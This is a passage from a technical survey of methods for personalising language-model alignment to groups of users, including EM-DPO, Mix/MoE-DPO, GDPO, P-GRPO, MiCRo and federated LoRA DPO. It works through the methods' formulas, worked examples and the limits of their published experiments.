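Park and colleagues also give a version that uses DPO policies in place of reward models. They call it ClusterDPO, and it is easy to confuse with the k-means baseline, which Chidambaram and colleagues call Cluster DPO. It works as follows:

1. Choose $K$ users at random and train one policy on each user's comparisons.
2. Draw $K$ users at random and place each with the policy that gives their choices the highest likelihood under the DPO formula.
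3. Update each policy for a few steps on the drawn users placed with it, then return to step 2.
4. After the last round, place every user with the policy that best explains their choices.

Each round involves only $K$ users. With 1,500 users and four clusters, about 37% of users would not have contributed after 375 rounds, so a developer would probably want to draw more users per round. Park and colleagues tested the version with reward models in their experiments.

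*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) reports a small test whose positive result proves little. The paper states the likelihood rule of Park and colleagues, but its experiment formed groups differently. The researchers trained GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small language model, on the Reddit TL;DR comparisons together with an embedding for each worker. They then divided 21 workers into two groups by embedding and trained a reward model for each group. These models picked the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a single model trained on all 21 workers.

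Guessing would score 50%, so none of the three models had learned much. The paper doesn't give the single model's accuracy on each group, and one group's choices may have been easier to predict. It is also unclear whether the embeddings captured tastes. The highest similarity the paper lists between two of the 21 workers was 0.80 when embeddings had eight numbers and 0.45 when they had 16. If the embeddings were random, the most similar of the 210 possible pairs would typically reach about 0.8 and 0.6 respectively. The researchers call the work preliminary.

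### EM-DPO

EM-DPO, the method of Chidambaram and colleagues, replaces hard assignment with responsibilities. It assumes that users belong to a finite number of types, that a user's choices are independent once the type is known, and that the prompts users receive don't depend on their type. Each cluster has a policy $\pi_k$ with its own implicit reward, $\hat r_k=\beta\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The policy gives the following probability to a user's choice of $y_w$ over a set of rejected responses $Y_l$:

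$$P_k(y_w\succ Y_l\mid x)=\frac{\exp\hat r_k(x,y_w)}{\sum_{y\in\{y_w\}\cup Y_l}\exp\hat r_k(x,y)}.$$

With one rejected response, this is the sigmoid of the reward margin, as in ordinary DPO. With two, it covers ternary choices.

Each round has two steps. The first, called the E-step, computes every user's responsibilities. For user $i$ and cluster $k$,

$$\gamma_{i,k}=\frac{\hat p_k\prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j)}{\sum_\ell \hat p_\ell\prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice } j)},$$

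where $\hat p_k$ is the current estimate of the cluster's share of users and the products run over all of the user's choices. This is Bayes' rule, with the shares as the prior. The chance of receiving a particular prompt is the same for every type, so it cancels.

The second step, the M-step, sets each share $\hat p_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{i,k}$ over all users. It then trains each policy on everyone's comparisons with the weighted DPO loss

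$$\mathcal L_k=-\sum_i\gamma_{i,k}\sum_j\log P_k(\text{choice } j \text{ of user } i).$$

In code, adding the logarithms of the probabilities is safer than multiplying the probabilities, because a product of several thousand probabilities becomes too small for a computer to represent.

The algorithm in the paper's main text leaves out $\beta$, but the derivation in the appendix includes it, and an implementation needs it. In the first section's example, a policy with log-ratios of +2 and −1 gave the short answer a probability of 57.4% at $\beta=0.1$. Without $\beta$, the same log-ratios would give 95.3%. If a second policy had the opposite log-ratios and an equal share, a single choice of the short answer would give the first policy a responsibility of 0.95 instead of 0.57. After a few comparisons, almost every responsibility would be close to 0 or 1, and the method would behave like hard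 assignment.

### One round by hand

Suppose there are two clusters with equal shares, and on a contested comparison the first policy gives the short answer a probability of 0.7 and the second gives it 0.3. After one short choice, a user's responsibility for the first cluster is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.7}{0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.3}=0.70.$$

A user who has answered five such comparisons and chosen the short answer four times has a responsibility of

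$$\frac{0.7^4\times0.3}{0.7^4\times0.3+0.3^4\times0.7}=\frac{0.0720}{0.0777}=0.93.$$

All five of this user's comparisons have a weight of 0.93 in the first policy's loss and 0.07 in the second's. These weights also apply to the one comparison in which the user chose the long answer, so the method treats that choice mostly as noise from someone who usually wants short answers.

If three more users have chosen short four times, three times and once out of five, their responsibilities for the first cluster are 0.93, 0.70 and 0.07. The average over the four users is 0.66, which becomes the first cluster's new share. In practice the policies also change, but if their predictions stayed the same, the responsibility for the user with a 3–2 split would rise from 0.70 to 0.82 in the next round because the first cluster now appears more common.

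The loss weights every comparison equally, so someone with 1,000 comparisons has about 31 times as much influence on a policy as someone with 32, even though both count equally towards the shares. To keep a few very active people from defining a cluster, a developer can cap the number of comparisons per user or divide each user's weight by their number of comparisons.

### What responsibilities change

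Hard assignment exaggerates the differences between clusters. In a large population with equal numbers of both types, where every user answers five contested comparisons, assigning users by majority puts 16% of them in the wrong cluster. Users in the short-answer cluster chose the short answer 75% of the time, compared with a true rate of 70% for that type, because members of the type who happened to choose mostly long answers are now in the other cluster. A model fitted to the cluster therefore learns the 75% rate. Further rounds don't correct the error because the same users stay in each cluster. Weighting users by their responsibilities keeps the estimate at 70%.

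The error is worse if there are no types. If everyone picks the short answer half the time, hard assignment still produces one cluster that chose it 69% of the time and another that chose it 31%. EM starting from predictions of 70% and 30% would move them to 64% and 36% after one round, then more and more slowly towards 50%.

Whatever the method, a developer cannot use the comparisons that formed the clusters to show that the clusters are real, but can test them with new comparisons from the same users. On new contested comparisons, users in the short-answer cluster would choose the short answer 50% of the time in the population without types and 63% of the time in the population with two types.

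These calculations assume a model that can fit the choice probabilities exactly and an unlimited number of users. With a language model trained for one pass over the data, neither step of EM is exact. In theory, a round of EM cannot make the recorded choices less likely as long as the M-step improves the weighted loss, but this doesn't guarantee that EM finds the best clusters.

### Starting the procedure

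The published algorithm starts with $K$ copies of the reference policy and equal shares. Every copy predicts 50% for every pair, so every responsibility equals $1/K$ and all the policies have the same loss. They would stay identical apart from random differences in training, so they must be separated first. Chidambaram and colleagues use the clusters from k-means to do this. They warn that EM is sensitive to its starting point and may stop at a saddle point, where the estimates no longer change although better ones exist.

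Starting from k-means again risks grouping users by subject rather than preference. If the first clusters separate programmers from travellers, the first policies do too, and later rounds may not undo the division. Clustering on the embedding differences described above would be a better start. If all users have answered the same prompts, clustering them by their answers would be better still, because the subjects are the same for everyone.

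ClusterDPO initialises its policies from random users, which is risky when there are several types of user. With four types that make up 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% of the population, the chance that four random users all come from different types is only 7.6%. Otherwise, at least two policies start from the same type, and another type has no policy of its own. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest starting from users' demographics instead, or asking a language model for an initial grouping.

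A sensible approach is to run the procedure from several starting points and keep the run that best predicts held-out choices. If two users share a cluster in one run but not in another, the data probably don't determine whether they belong together.

### Choosing the number of clusters

EM-DPO needs the number of clusters in advance. Chidambaram and colleagues choose it with a validation set, which should contain many comparisons from a small but diverse set of users. For each number of clusters they try, they find the policy with the highest average reward margin for each validation group and record that margin.

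Accuracy showed no trend on either dataset as the number of clusters changed. The margins peaked at four clusters or rose only slightly beyond that, so the researchers used four for both. The polling data had four countries, but the personality data had three types. The levelling off at four therefore shows that adding clusters no longer raises the margins by much, not that there are four types of user.

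Another weakness of the average margin is that it rewards overconfidence. Suppose users choose the short answer 70% of the time. A policy that puts the probability of that choice at 70% has an average margin of 0.34, and one that puts it at 95% has an average margin of 1.18. Both are right 70% of the time, but the first has an average loss of 0.61 and the second has an average loss of 0.93, which is worse than the 0.69 of a policy that always predicts 50%.

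Something similar may have happened in the polling experiment. For Pakistani users, the best EM-DPO policy had an average margin of 1.62, compared with 1.18 for policies trained with the true labels, yet it was slightly less accurate (76.7% against 77.9%). Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO may have found additional structure within the countries. Alternatively, five rounds of training may have made its predictions more extreme.

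A better measure is the loss on choices that played no part in placing the user. The developer trains the policies without the validation users, computes each validation user's responsibilities from half of their comparisons, and predicts the other half with

$$\sum_k\gamma_{i,k}\,P_k(\text{choice}).$$

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities predicted for users' choices. If it falls clearly from two clusters to three, and adding more clusters then changes it no more than using a different starting point does, three is enough. The same test can compare one cluster with several, so it can show that the developer should not split users at all. Because the test only measures how well the clusters predict choices, the developer also needs to check that the smallest cluster has enough comparisons to train a usable policy.

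### Memory and training runs

Chidambaram and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B for one epoch with $\beta=0.1$, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and a batch size of 4. They ran five rounds of EM on eight 80 GB H100 GPUs, and each DPO run took about 15 minutes on average. If each round needs one run per cluster, four clusters take 20 runs, or about five hours if run one after another. Trying every number of clusters from two to six would take 100 runs, or about 25 hours, for a single starting point. K-means followed by DPO needs only one run per cluster.

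Memory grows in proportion to the number of clusters. Four policies with seven billion parameters each take about 56 GB at 16 bits per parameter, not counting the gradients and other values needed for training. Computation grows at least as fast, because more clusters may also need more rounds.

The policies don't all have to be in memory together. If they share no parameters, the M-step splits into separate training problems, which can run one after another or on different machines. The E-step needs only each policy's log-probabilities for the recorded responses. With four policies and 48,000 comparisons of two responses each, that is 384,000 numbers per round. The reference policy's log-probabilities need computing only once.

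The developer can also avoid training every policy on every comparison by placing each user in one randomly chosen cluster per round. The user's responsibilities add up to one, so they can serve as the probabilities. Each comparison then trains only one policy per round, and a round takes about as much compute as one pooled DPO run. Random assignment adds some noise, but it avoids the exaggeration that comes from always choosing the most likely cluster.

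### Signs of failure

Chidambaram and colleagues don't report collapsed or duplicate clusters. Most of the signs in this table follow from the formulas, and no published examples of failure support them.

| Failure | Responsibilities | Margins on validation users |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed cluster | Close to zero for nearly everyone | Lower than another policy's for every user |
| Duplicate clusters | In the same ratio for every user | Almost equal for every user |
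| Two types in one cluster | Can look decisive | Low for some users under every policy |
| Clusters by subject | Predictable from the prompts alone | Depend on the prompt's subject more than on the user |
| Memorised choices | Near 0 or 1, but different on new comparisons | Far below the margins in training |
| Too few contested comparisons | Close to the cluster shares | Clearly different between policies |

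A cluster can collapse quickly. If its policy gives each of a user's 32 choices a probability of 50%, another cluster's policy gives each 60%, and the two clusters have equal prior shares, the weaker cluster's responsibility for that user is only 0.3%. The collapsed policy may still change a lot in training, because RMSprop, the optimiser in the EM-DPO experiments, rescales gradients by their recent size and can take large steps even when the weights are small. The policy can then overfit the few users who still have noticeable weight. The developer can remove the cluster or restart it from the users whose choices the other policies predict worst.

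When two clusters' policies make the same predictions, the clusters' responsibilities for a user differ only because of their shares. If the shares are 0.3 and 0.1, the first cluster's responsibility for every user is three times the second's. The developer can add the two responsibilities together and train one policy, which saves a training run in every round.

In the personality experiment, EM-DPO failed to separate two opposite personalities. With one binary choice per user, their best margins were 0.12 and 0.13, compared with 0.59 for the third personality. With true labels, the opposites' margins were 0.98 and 1.23. A developer without labels would see only that some validation users had low margins under every policy. The low margins here came from the data, because anonymous binary choices cannot separate exact opposites. In other cases, more clusters might help such users.

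EM-DPO can cluster users by the subject of their prompts, even though the probability of a prompt cancels out of the responsibilities. A policy that happens to train mostly on programmers' comparisons gets better at predicting choices about code, whoever makes them, so more programmers are then assigned to it. A classifier trained to predict responsibilities from prompts alone will detect this, but it may also succeed if programmers really do have different tastes. If the policies make different predictions on the common prompts, and each policy's predictions match its own users' answers, the clusters reflect more than subject.

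Memorisation is a particular risk when the same comparisons train the policies and determine the responsibilities. Suppose training on a user's 32 comparisons raises one policy's probability for each recorded choice from 55% to 60%, while the other policy stays at 55%. If the clusters have equal shares, the user's responsibility for the first policy becomes 0.94, even if both policies would predict the user's next choice equally well. Each round then reinforces the user's initial cluster assignment. Using half of each user's comparisons for training and the other half for responsibilities prevents this, but leaves less data for each.

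Responsibilities close to the cluster shares can mean either that two clusters are duplicates or that users have answered too few contested comparisons. The developer has to compare the policies' margins to tell which. If the policies make the same predictions, the developer should merge the clusters. If they make clearly different predictions on some pairs, the clusters may be sound, and the users need to answer more comparisons like those.

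## Training one shared model that depends on group membership

Using a separate policy for each cluster multiplies the memory needed, and each policy has to learn from its own cluster's comparisons even the preferences that all users share, such as preferring correct answers to wrong ones. A developer can avoid much of this duplication by sharing most of the model across users and making a small part depend on cluster membership.

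Sharing the network can save a lot of memory. The final layer of Mistral 7B, the model in the EM-DPO experiments, turns the network's internal features into probabilities for the next piece of text. It has about 131 million parameters, so one shared network with four such layers would take about 15 GB, compared with 56 GB for four separate policies. The shared network trains on everyone's comparisons, so a small cluster has to supply data only for what distinguishes it. But the clusters' policies cannot differ as much. A separate final layer can change the probabilities of certain words, but only in response to features that the shared network already computes.

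### One likelihood for several experts

Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, model preference data as coming from several hidden "experts". Expert $k$ has its own policy $\pi_k$ and its own reward function, and each comparison comes from expert $k$ with probability $w_k(x)$, the expert's mixture weight. If $m_k$ is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one according to expert $k$, the recorded choice has probability

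$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sum_k w_k(x)\,\sigma(m_k).$$

Mix-DPO and MoE-DPO both use the mixture of Bradley-Terry models from the first section. The component models, called experts, can be separate final layers (heads) on one shared network or complete copies of the model. Mix-DPO uses the same mixture weights for every prompt, while MoE-DPO (short for "mixture of experts") uses a small gating network to predict the weights from the prompt.

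Training could maximise the logarithm of this probability directly, but the sum inside the logarithm ties the experts together, and Bohne and colleagues warn that the gradients are very unstable. They maximise a lower bound instead. For any probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_K$ that add up to one,

$$\log\sum_k w_k(x)\,\sigma(m_k)\;\ge\;\sum_k q_k\log\sigma(m_k)\;-\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,w).$$

To see why, write each term of the sum as $q_k$ times the ratio $w_k\sigma(m_k)/q_k$. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, which gives the right-hand side. The two sides are equal when the ratio is the same for every expert, which happens if

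$$q_k=\frac{w_k(x)\,\sigma(m_k)}{\sum_j w_j(x)\,\sigma(m_j)}.$$

This is the responsibility of expert $k$ for the comparison. Suppose two experts with equal weights give the recorded choice probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The true log-likelihood is $\log 0.5=-0.693$. If both values of $q$ are 0.5, the bound is −0.780. If $q$ is set to the responsibilities, 0.7 and 0.3, the first term is −0.611 and the KL divergence is 0.082, so the bound equals the true log-likelihood, −0.693.

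Once the responsibilities are fixed, the bound splits into a separate term for each expert. For each batch of comparisons, the algorithm then does the following:

1. Compute the responsibilities from the current rewards and weights.
2. Update each expert's policy, weighting every comparison by the expert's responsibility for it.
3. Recompute the experts' rewards from their new policies.
4. Recompute the responsibilities and use them to update the mixture weights.

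In Mix-DPO, each expert's new weight is its average responsibility over the batch. In MoE-DPO, the gating network learns to predict the responsibilities from the prompt, with the loss $-\sum_k q_k\log w_k(x)$. Bohne and colleagues note that the gating network could also receive user metadata, such as a profile, in which case two people with the same prompt could get different weights.

With fixed weights, every user who types the same prompt gets a sample from the same distribution over responses, $\sum_k w_k\pi_k(y\mid x)$. To personalise responses, the developer has to choose an expert for each user or make the weights depend on something known about the user.

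### The loss for each expert

It would be natural to train each expert with the weighted DPO loss of EM-DPO. Bohne and colleagues add a correction to it. Let

$$s_k=\frac{w_k\,e^{r_k}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{r_j}}$$

be expert $k$'s share of the combined reward of a response, with the weights and rewards taken at that prompt and response. The loss for the expert is then

$$-\,\mathbb E\left[q_k\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_k(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_k(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\log\frac{s_k(x,y_w)}{s_k(x,y_l)}\right)\right].$$

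With a single expert, $s_k$ is always 1 and the formula reduces to ordinary DPO.

The correction comes from the objective that Bohne and colleagues set for the policies. They define a combined reward, $r=\log\sum_k w_k\exp r_k$, and train the mixture of experts to maximise it while keeping each expert close to its reference policy. They then derive an adjusted reward for each expert, $r_k-\log(s_k/w_k)$. Substituting the definition of $s_k$ shows that this adjusted reward equals $r$ for every expert. All the experts therefore maximise the same reward, and if they share a reference policy, they have the same best policy.

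This is a problem for anyone who wants a different policy for each cluster. The experts' rewards can differ at the optimum, but the differences are in the correction terms, not in the text the experts write. Training may stop well short of the optimum, and the heads in the published experiment did behave differently. Even so, a developer who wants distinct policies has good reason to omit the correction and use the plain weighted DPO loss, under which each expert's best policy follows its own reward.

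### What one binary answer reveals

The main difference from EM-DPO is that Mix-DPO and MoE-DPO compute responsibilities separately for each comparison, without using any record of who made it. EM-DPO multiplies the probabilities of all of a user's choices to compute one set of responsibilities for that user.

Bohne and colleagues tested Mix-DPO on film reviews written by GPT-2, a small language model. For 25,000 prompts from the IMDb review dataset, they generated pairs of completions and labelled the preferred one according to sentiment, informativeness or grammar. These three annotation styles stood in for different tastes, as the experiment involved no real users. They trained a model with three heads on the comparisons for three epochs, starting each mixture weight at one third.

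By the end, the heads' average responsibilities for comparisons of their corresponding annotation styles were about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. A head that could not recognise its style at all would average 0.33, and one that recognised it perfectly would average 1. Bohne and colleagues nevertheless interpret the result as a clear separation. An average of 0.35 would result if one head gave each recorded choice a probability of 53.8% and the other two gave it 50%.

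A single answer cannot reveal much more than this unless the experts' predictions differ widely. Distinguishing three equally common experts takes 1.58 bits of information, and a two-valued answer carries at most one bit. Noise reduces the amount further. If users of two equally common types choose the short answer 70% and 30% of the time, one such choice carries only 0.12 bits about the user's type.

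Linking each user's answers would make a large difference. If a user answered 32 comparisons and each favoured the same head by 53.8% to 50%, that head's responsibility for the user would be 0.84. To use MoE-DPO for clusters of users, a developer can keep the shared network and its heads but multiply the likelihoods over each user's comparisons, as EM-DPO does, before computing the responsibilities.

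Responsibilities for single comparisons do suit cases where one person's preferences vary by context. Someone might want short answers to factual questions and long answers to personal ones, and a comparison-level method can assign those choices to different experts. With anonymous data, however, it cannot distinguish this person from two people who each have one consistent taste. The limits on anonymous binary choices described earlier also apply, because a variational bound cannot recover a distinction that the likelihood does not contain.

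After training, the heads had specialised to some extent, but they did not each correspond to one annotation style. On 10,000 test prompts, the second head produced the most positive reviews, with a sentiment score of 0.720, compared with 0.616 and 0.632 for the others. Its reviews were almost as informative as the first head's, scoring 0.394 against 0.396. The first and third heads scored nearly the same on grammar, at 0.263 and 0.267.

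Bohne and colleagues also describe optional penalties that keep the responsibilities spread out early in training, so that no expert drops out, and a confidence term that makes them more decisive later. The published formula for the adjusted responsibilities has the signs of the exploration and confidence terms reversed, so implementers should derive it again. The confidence term makes responsibilities more decisive without adding information. For example, if a strong confidence term squares the likelihoods, a single choice with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 produces a responsibility of 0.84 instead of 0.70, which would be correct if the person had made the choice twice.

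### What the gating network can use

A responsibility depends on the user's choice, but the gating network has to predict the weights before the user has seen any response. If the average responsibility for the short-answer expert is 0.8 in comparisons from phones and 0.4 in those from desktop computers, a gate that receives the device type will learn to reproduce those averages. If the responsibilities are all close to one third, the gate will learn to predict weights close to one third for every input.

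In the published test of MoE-DPO, Bohne and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training the gate in advance. They combined 25,000 comparisons of film reviews with 25,000 of book reviews and trained a linear classifier for 5,000 steps to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. It reached an accuracy of about 65%. They used this classifier as the gate, and either froze it or continued to train it alongside two experts.

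Bohne and colleagues describe the two sources as user groups, but the goal for both was a positive review. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can assign different subjects to different experts, and it includes no groups with opposing tastes. A gate that receives only the prompt will readily divide comparisons by subject, which is one of the failures described in the previous section when the aim is to cluster users. Gating on user metadata might work better, but Bohne and colleagues only propose it.

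### GDPO and the distribution of beliefs

In group distributional preference optimisation (GDPO), the whole model is shared and the condition is part of the text. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, want a model whose answers are as varied as the opinions of a particular group. They define a belief as the degree to which a person agrees with a stance, and they divide the writing of a response into two stages:

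$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_b p_\theta(b\mid x)\,p_\theta(y\mid x,b).$$

The model first writes a belief $b$, consisting of a special marker and a short description such as "very bad job". It then writes a response that expresses the belief. Each stage has its own part of the loss.

The calibration part trains the first stage. For every prompt, the developer specifies a target distribution $p^*$ over the possible beliefs, usually the share of the group that holds each one. The loss is

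$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(b\mid x),\,p^*(b\mid x)\big)-\log p_\theta(b\mid x).$$

The KL term uses only the probability of the marker, and the other term teaches the model to write the belief in full. When one survey question asked how well the European Union was responding to climate change, 56% of the group answered "somewhat good job", 24% "somewhat bad job", 8% "very bad job" and 6% "very good job", while 6% gave no opinion. A calibrated model would begin about one response in twelve with "very bad job".

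The second stage uses the DPO loss with the belief in the input:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x,b)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x,b)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x,b)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x,b)}\right).$$

Here $y_w$ is a response that expresses $b$, and $y_l$ is a response that expresses another belief. Two people with opposite opinions may rank the same responses in opposite orders, but the model can fit both rankings because their records have different beliefs in the input.

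Both parts are necessary. When Yao and colleagues trained with the second part alone, the model's distribution of beliefs did not move effectively towards the target. Training with the first part alone brought the distribution much closer, but that part does not teach the model which response fits a belief.

In the second stage, the model's responses often did not express the belief it had just written. Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check whether each response contained that belief. For Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, 57% to 59% of responses did so, depending on the country. The distribution of opinions in the responses could therefore be further from the target than the distribution of belief markers.

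### Is a belief the same as a cluster?

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, describe GDPO as conditioning the DPO loss on cluster membership and needing chosen and rejected responses for each cluster. But Yao and colleagues' formulas contain no cluster. They condition on a belief about one prompt, held by some members of a single group, and the same person can hold different beliefs about different prompts. Yao and colleagues trained separate models for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, and they list the need for a separate model per group among the method's limitations.

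GDPO needs pairs, as the description says, but in the original method those pairs have belief labels. It also needs a belief distribution for every training prompt, which the description leaves out. Yao and colleagues took these distributions from GlobalOpinionQA, the polling data also used to simulate EM-DPO's users. GPT-3.5 paraphrased the questions and wrote a response for each possible answer. The preferred responses followed the country's answer percentages, and the rejected responses expressed other beliefs chosen at random. The smaller datasets ranged from 4,960 training pairs for South Africa to 14,321 for the United States, and the larger ones from 54,896 to 176,905.

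A second experiment used real Amazon reviews of 692 films. Customers' star ratings served as beliefs, and their reviews served as responses. In each pair, the preferred review had the stated rating, and the rejected review was of the same film but had a different rating. The smaller version of the experiment had 13,825 training pairs and the larger one had 73,804.

An ordinary preference log has neither belief labels nor target distributions. Yao and colleagues suggest inferring beliefs with stance detection, which classifies the position a text takes, or treating them as hidden variables in future work.

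Even with suitable data, GDPO in its original form would not tailor its answers to each user. Suppose 70% of users want short answers and 30% want long ones, and the model treats these preferences as beliefs. A calibrated model writes a short answer 70% of the time, whoever is asking. It matches the user's preference in 58% of cases ($0.7^2+0.3^2$), whereas a model that always wrote short answers would match it in 70%. Reproducing a group's mix of preferences is useful for simulating a survey or showing a range of opinions. To personalise answers, the developer has to condition the model on the individual user's preference.

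### DPO with the cluster in the input

Replacing the belief with a cluster label turns the second part of GDPO into a simple method for inferred clusters. The developer adds a short label, such as "reader type 2", to each prompt and trains one policy with the loss

$$-\sum_i\sum_k\gamma_{i,k}\sum_j\log\sigma\big(m_{ij}(k)\big),$$

where $\gamma_{i,k}$ is user $i$'s responsibility for cluster $k$, and $m_{ij}(k)$ is the reward margin of the user's $j$-th comparison when the label is $k$. The reference policy has never seen the labels, so its probabilities can be computed without them. This loss could replace the separate training runs in EM-DPO. Its data needs are the same: comparisons, with user identifiers that link each person's choices.

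The model might ignore the label, because the label makes little difference to the loss on most comparisons. If one type of user chooses the short answer 70% of the time and an equally common type chooses it 30% of the time, knowing the type reduces the best possible loss on a contested comparison from 0.693 to 0.611. If only one comparison in four is contested, the average reduction is about 0.02. A developer can check whether the label has an effect by swapping the labels on held-out contested comparisons. If the predictions hardly change, the clusters do not yet have different policies, and a separate final layer for each cluster may work better.

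### P-GRPO: rewards instead of pairs

Wang and colleagues, who work at Apple, use reinforcement learning. Their starting point is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, each response $i$ receives a reward $R_i$, and the response's advantage is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_G}{\sigma_G},$$

where $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $G$ rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. As in DPO, a KL penalty keeps the policy near its reference.

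The personalised version, P-GRPO, compares each reward with the past rewards of the user's cluster $p$:

$$\tilde A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}.$$

The algorithm stores three numbers for each cluster: the count of rewards, their running mean and a running sum of squared deviations. The clusters share everything else. The model does not need the cluster label as an input, and the prompt includes information about the user, such as age and viewing history. Cluster membership therefore affects how strongly training reinforces a response, and the model's behaviour varies between users because their prompts differ.

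A little algebra connects the two advantages:

$$\tilde A_i=\frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_p}\,\hat A_i+\frac{\mu_G-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}.$$

Suppose past rewards in a cluster have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while rewards for the responses to the current prompt have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A response with a reward of 0.35 has an advantage of −1 in GRPO and +0.5 in P-GRPO. A response with a reward of 0.45 has an advantage of +1 in GRPO and +1.5 in P-GRPO. P-GRPO reinforces both responses because their rewards are above the cluster's past mean.

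Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO favours the majority because it mixes rewards from different kinds of user. By their own definitions, however, all $G$ responses answer one prompt for one user, so mixing occurs only if the normalisation runs across a batch of different users' prompts. Their numerical example does not establish a difference between GRPO and P-GRPO either. In the example, 90%, 10% and 50% of responses succeed for three groups of users, and the average size of GRPO's advantages is 0.6, 0.6 and 1. P-GRPO's formula gives the same figures if every prompt in a user group has the same success rate.

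The methods differ when prompts within a cluster differ. Adding the same amount to every advantage for a prompt has almost no effect on the average update, because a policy cannot make all possible responses more likely at once. Dividing by response length, as GRPO does, leaves a small effect. The main change to the average update is therefore the factor $\sigma_G/\sigma_p$, which gives more weight to prompts on which the responses vary a lot in quality. The formula may also make individual updates more or less noisy, depending on how well the cluster's history predicts the reward on the current prompt.

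### What P-GRPO needs in place of comparisons

P-GRPO needs a reward for every response the model generates during training, but it doesn't need preferred and rejected responses. With 48,000 prompts and eight responses to each, one pass requires 384,000 new responses and a reward for each. DPO on 48,000 comparisons only has to calculate the probabilities of 96,000 existing responses, which takes much less compute than generating new ones.

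Wang and colleagues could calculate rewards automatically because their datasets included reference answers. In the film recommendation task, the model chose which of four films a user watched next, and most of the reward depended on whether the choice was right. For book reviews, song reviews and song descriptions, the reward measured how closely the generated text matched a reference in wording and meaning. This penalises a response that uses different words, even if the user would have liked it just as much.

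A chatbot's log rarely contains a reference answer for each user. If it contains comparisons, the developer can train a reward model for each cluster and use it to score new responses. P-GRPO then requires the same comparisons as the other methods, and the developer must also run reinforcement learning.

It also needs cluster labels before training starts, and the experiments took these from sources other than preferences between responses. For film recommendations, k-means grouped 6,040 users by age, gender and occupation. For book reviews, the review's star rating served as the cluster. For song descriptions, k-means used the descriptions of songs that people had played, and the song reviews came from seven invented personas. When Wang and colleagues randomised the film labels, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.3% with half of them random and to 72.0% with all of them random. The method therefore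 tolerates some misplaced users, but its benefit disappears if the clusters are meaningless.

Having too many clusters can make accuracy uneven. The gap between the best-served and worst-served cluster was 7 percentage points with 20 clusters and 27 with 50. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to having too few examples in each cluster. Part of it may be chance, since the highest and lowest accuracies among 50 small clusters would be further apart than among 20 larger ones even if the model served them all equally well.

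Early in training, a cluster has too few rewards for a reliable standard deviation, so P-GRPO uses statistics from the current batch during a warm-up phase. Later, the running mean can lag behind as the policy improves, because it gives the first rewards as much weight as the latest ones. Wang and colleagues also assume that users' tastes and clusters do not change.

### MiCRo: learning to route from a few labelled examples

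Some methods share a reward model rather than a policy. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) freezes a three-billion-parameter reward model and trains several small reward heads on top of it, along with a router that predicts each head's weight from the prompt. The loss is the mixture likelihood that MoE-DPO also starts from, plus a penalty that discourages the router from relying on one head. This stage uses ordinary comparisons without labels for users or tastes.

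The comparisons came from two public datasets of responses rated for qualities such as humour, scientific rigour and verbosity. Shen and colleagues derived a separate preference from each quality. They removed the training pairs on which all the qualities favoured the same response, which makes the heads easier to separate than they would be in a typical log.

The second stage teaches the router what a particular user wants. It uses about 50 comparisons per quality, each with a statement of the context, such as an instruction that the user values humour. That came to 450 comparisons for one dataset and 250 for the other. The router's target weight for head $k$ is proportional to

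$$f_k(x,c)\;p_k^{1/\tau},$$

where $f_k$ is the router's current weight given the prompt $x$ and context $c$, and $p_k$ is the probability that the head gives to the recorded choice. When the temperature $\tau$ is 1, this is the same formula as the responsibility for a single comparison. The router then learns to predict these targets from the prompt and context.

On the dataset with nine qualities, the labelled examples raised average accuracy from about 70% to at least 82%. A small number of examples is enough because the heads already exist and the context states the taste explicitly. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real users often leave their wishes unstated, and they do not test whether the router could learn from hints in a conversation. The method produces a reward model, so the developer still has to train a policy with it or use it to choose among several responses. The reward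 model could supply the rewards that P-GRPO requires.

Because nobody specifies what the heads should learn, one may end up giving harmful responses high scores. Shen and colleagues recommend testing each head on safety data and disabling any that scores rejected responses unusually highly.

### Private adapters in federated DPO

Federated training is for comparisons that cannot leave the client (a hospital, company or personal device) where they originated. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) combines a shared base model with a small private adapter for each client. A LoRA adapter adds the product of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix without changing its shape. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix, a rank-8 adapter adds 12,288 parameters, about 2% of the original 589,824.

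In each round, a server sends the base model to the clients. Each client attaches its own adapter, trains both on its own preference comparisons with the DPO loss, and returns only the change in the base model. The server averages these changes. The adapters, which stay on the clients, can learn some of the differences in preference that would otherwise cause conflicting updates to the base model. They do not reduce communication, because every client still sends an update for the entire base model.

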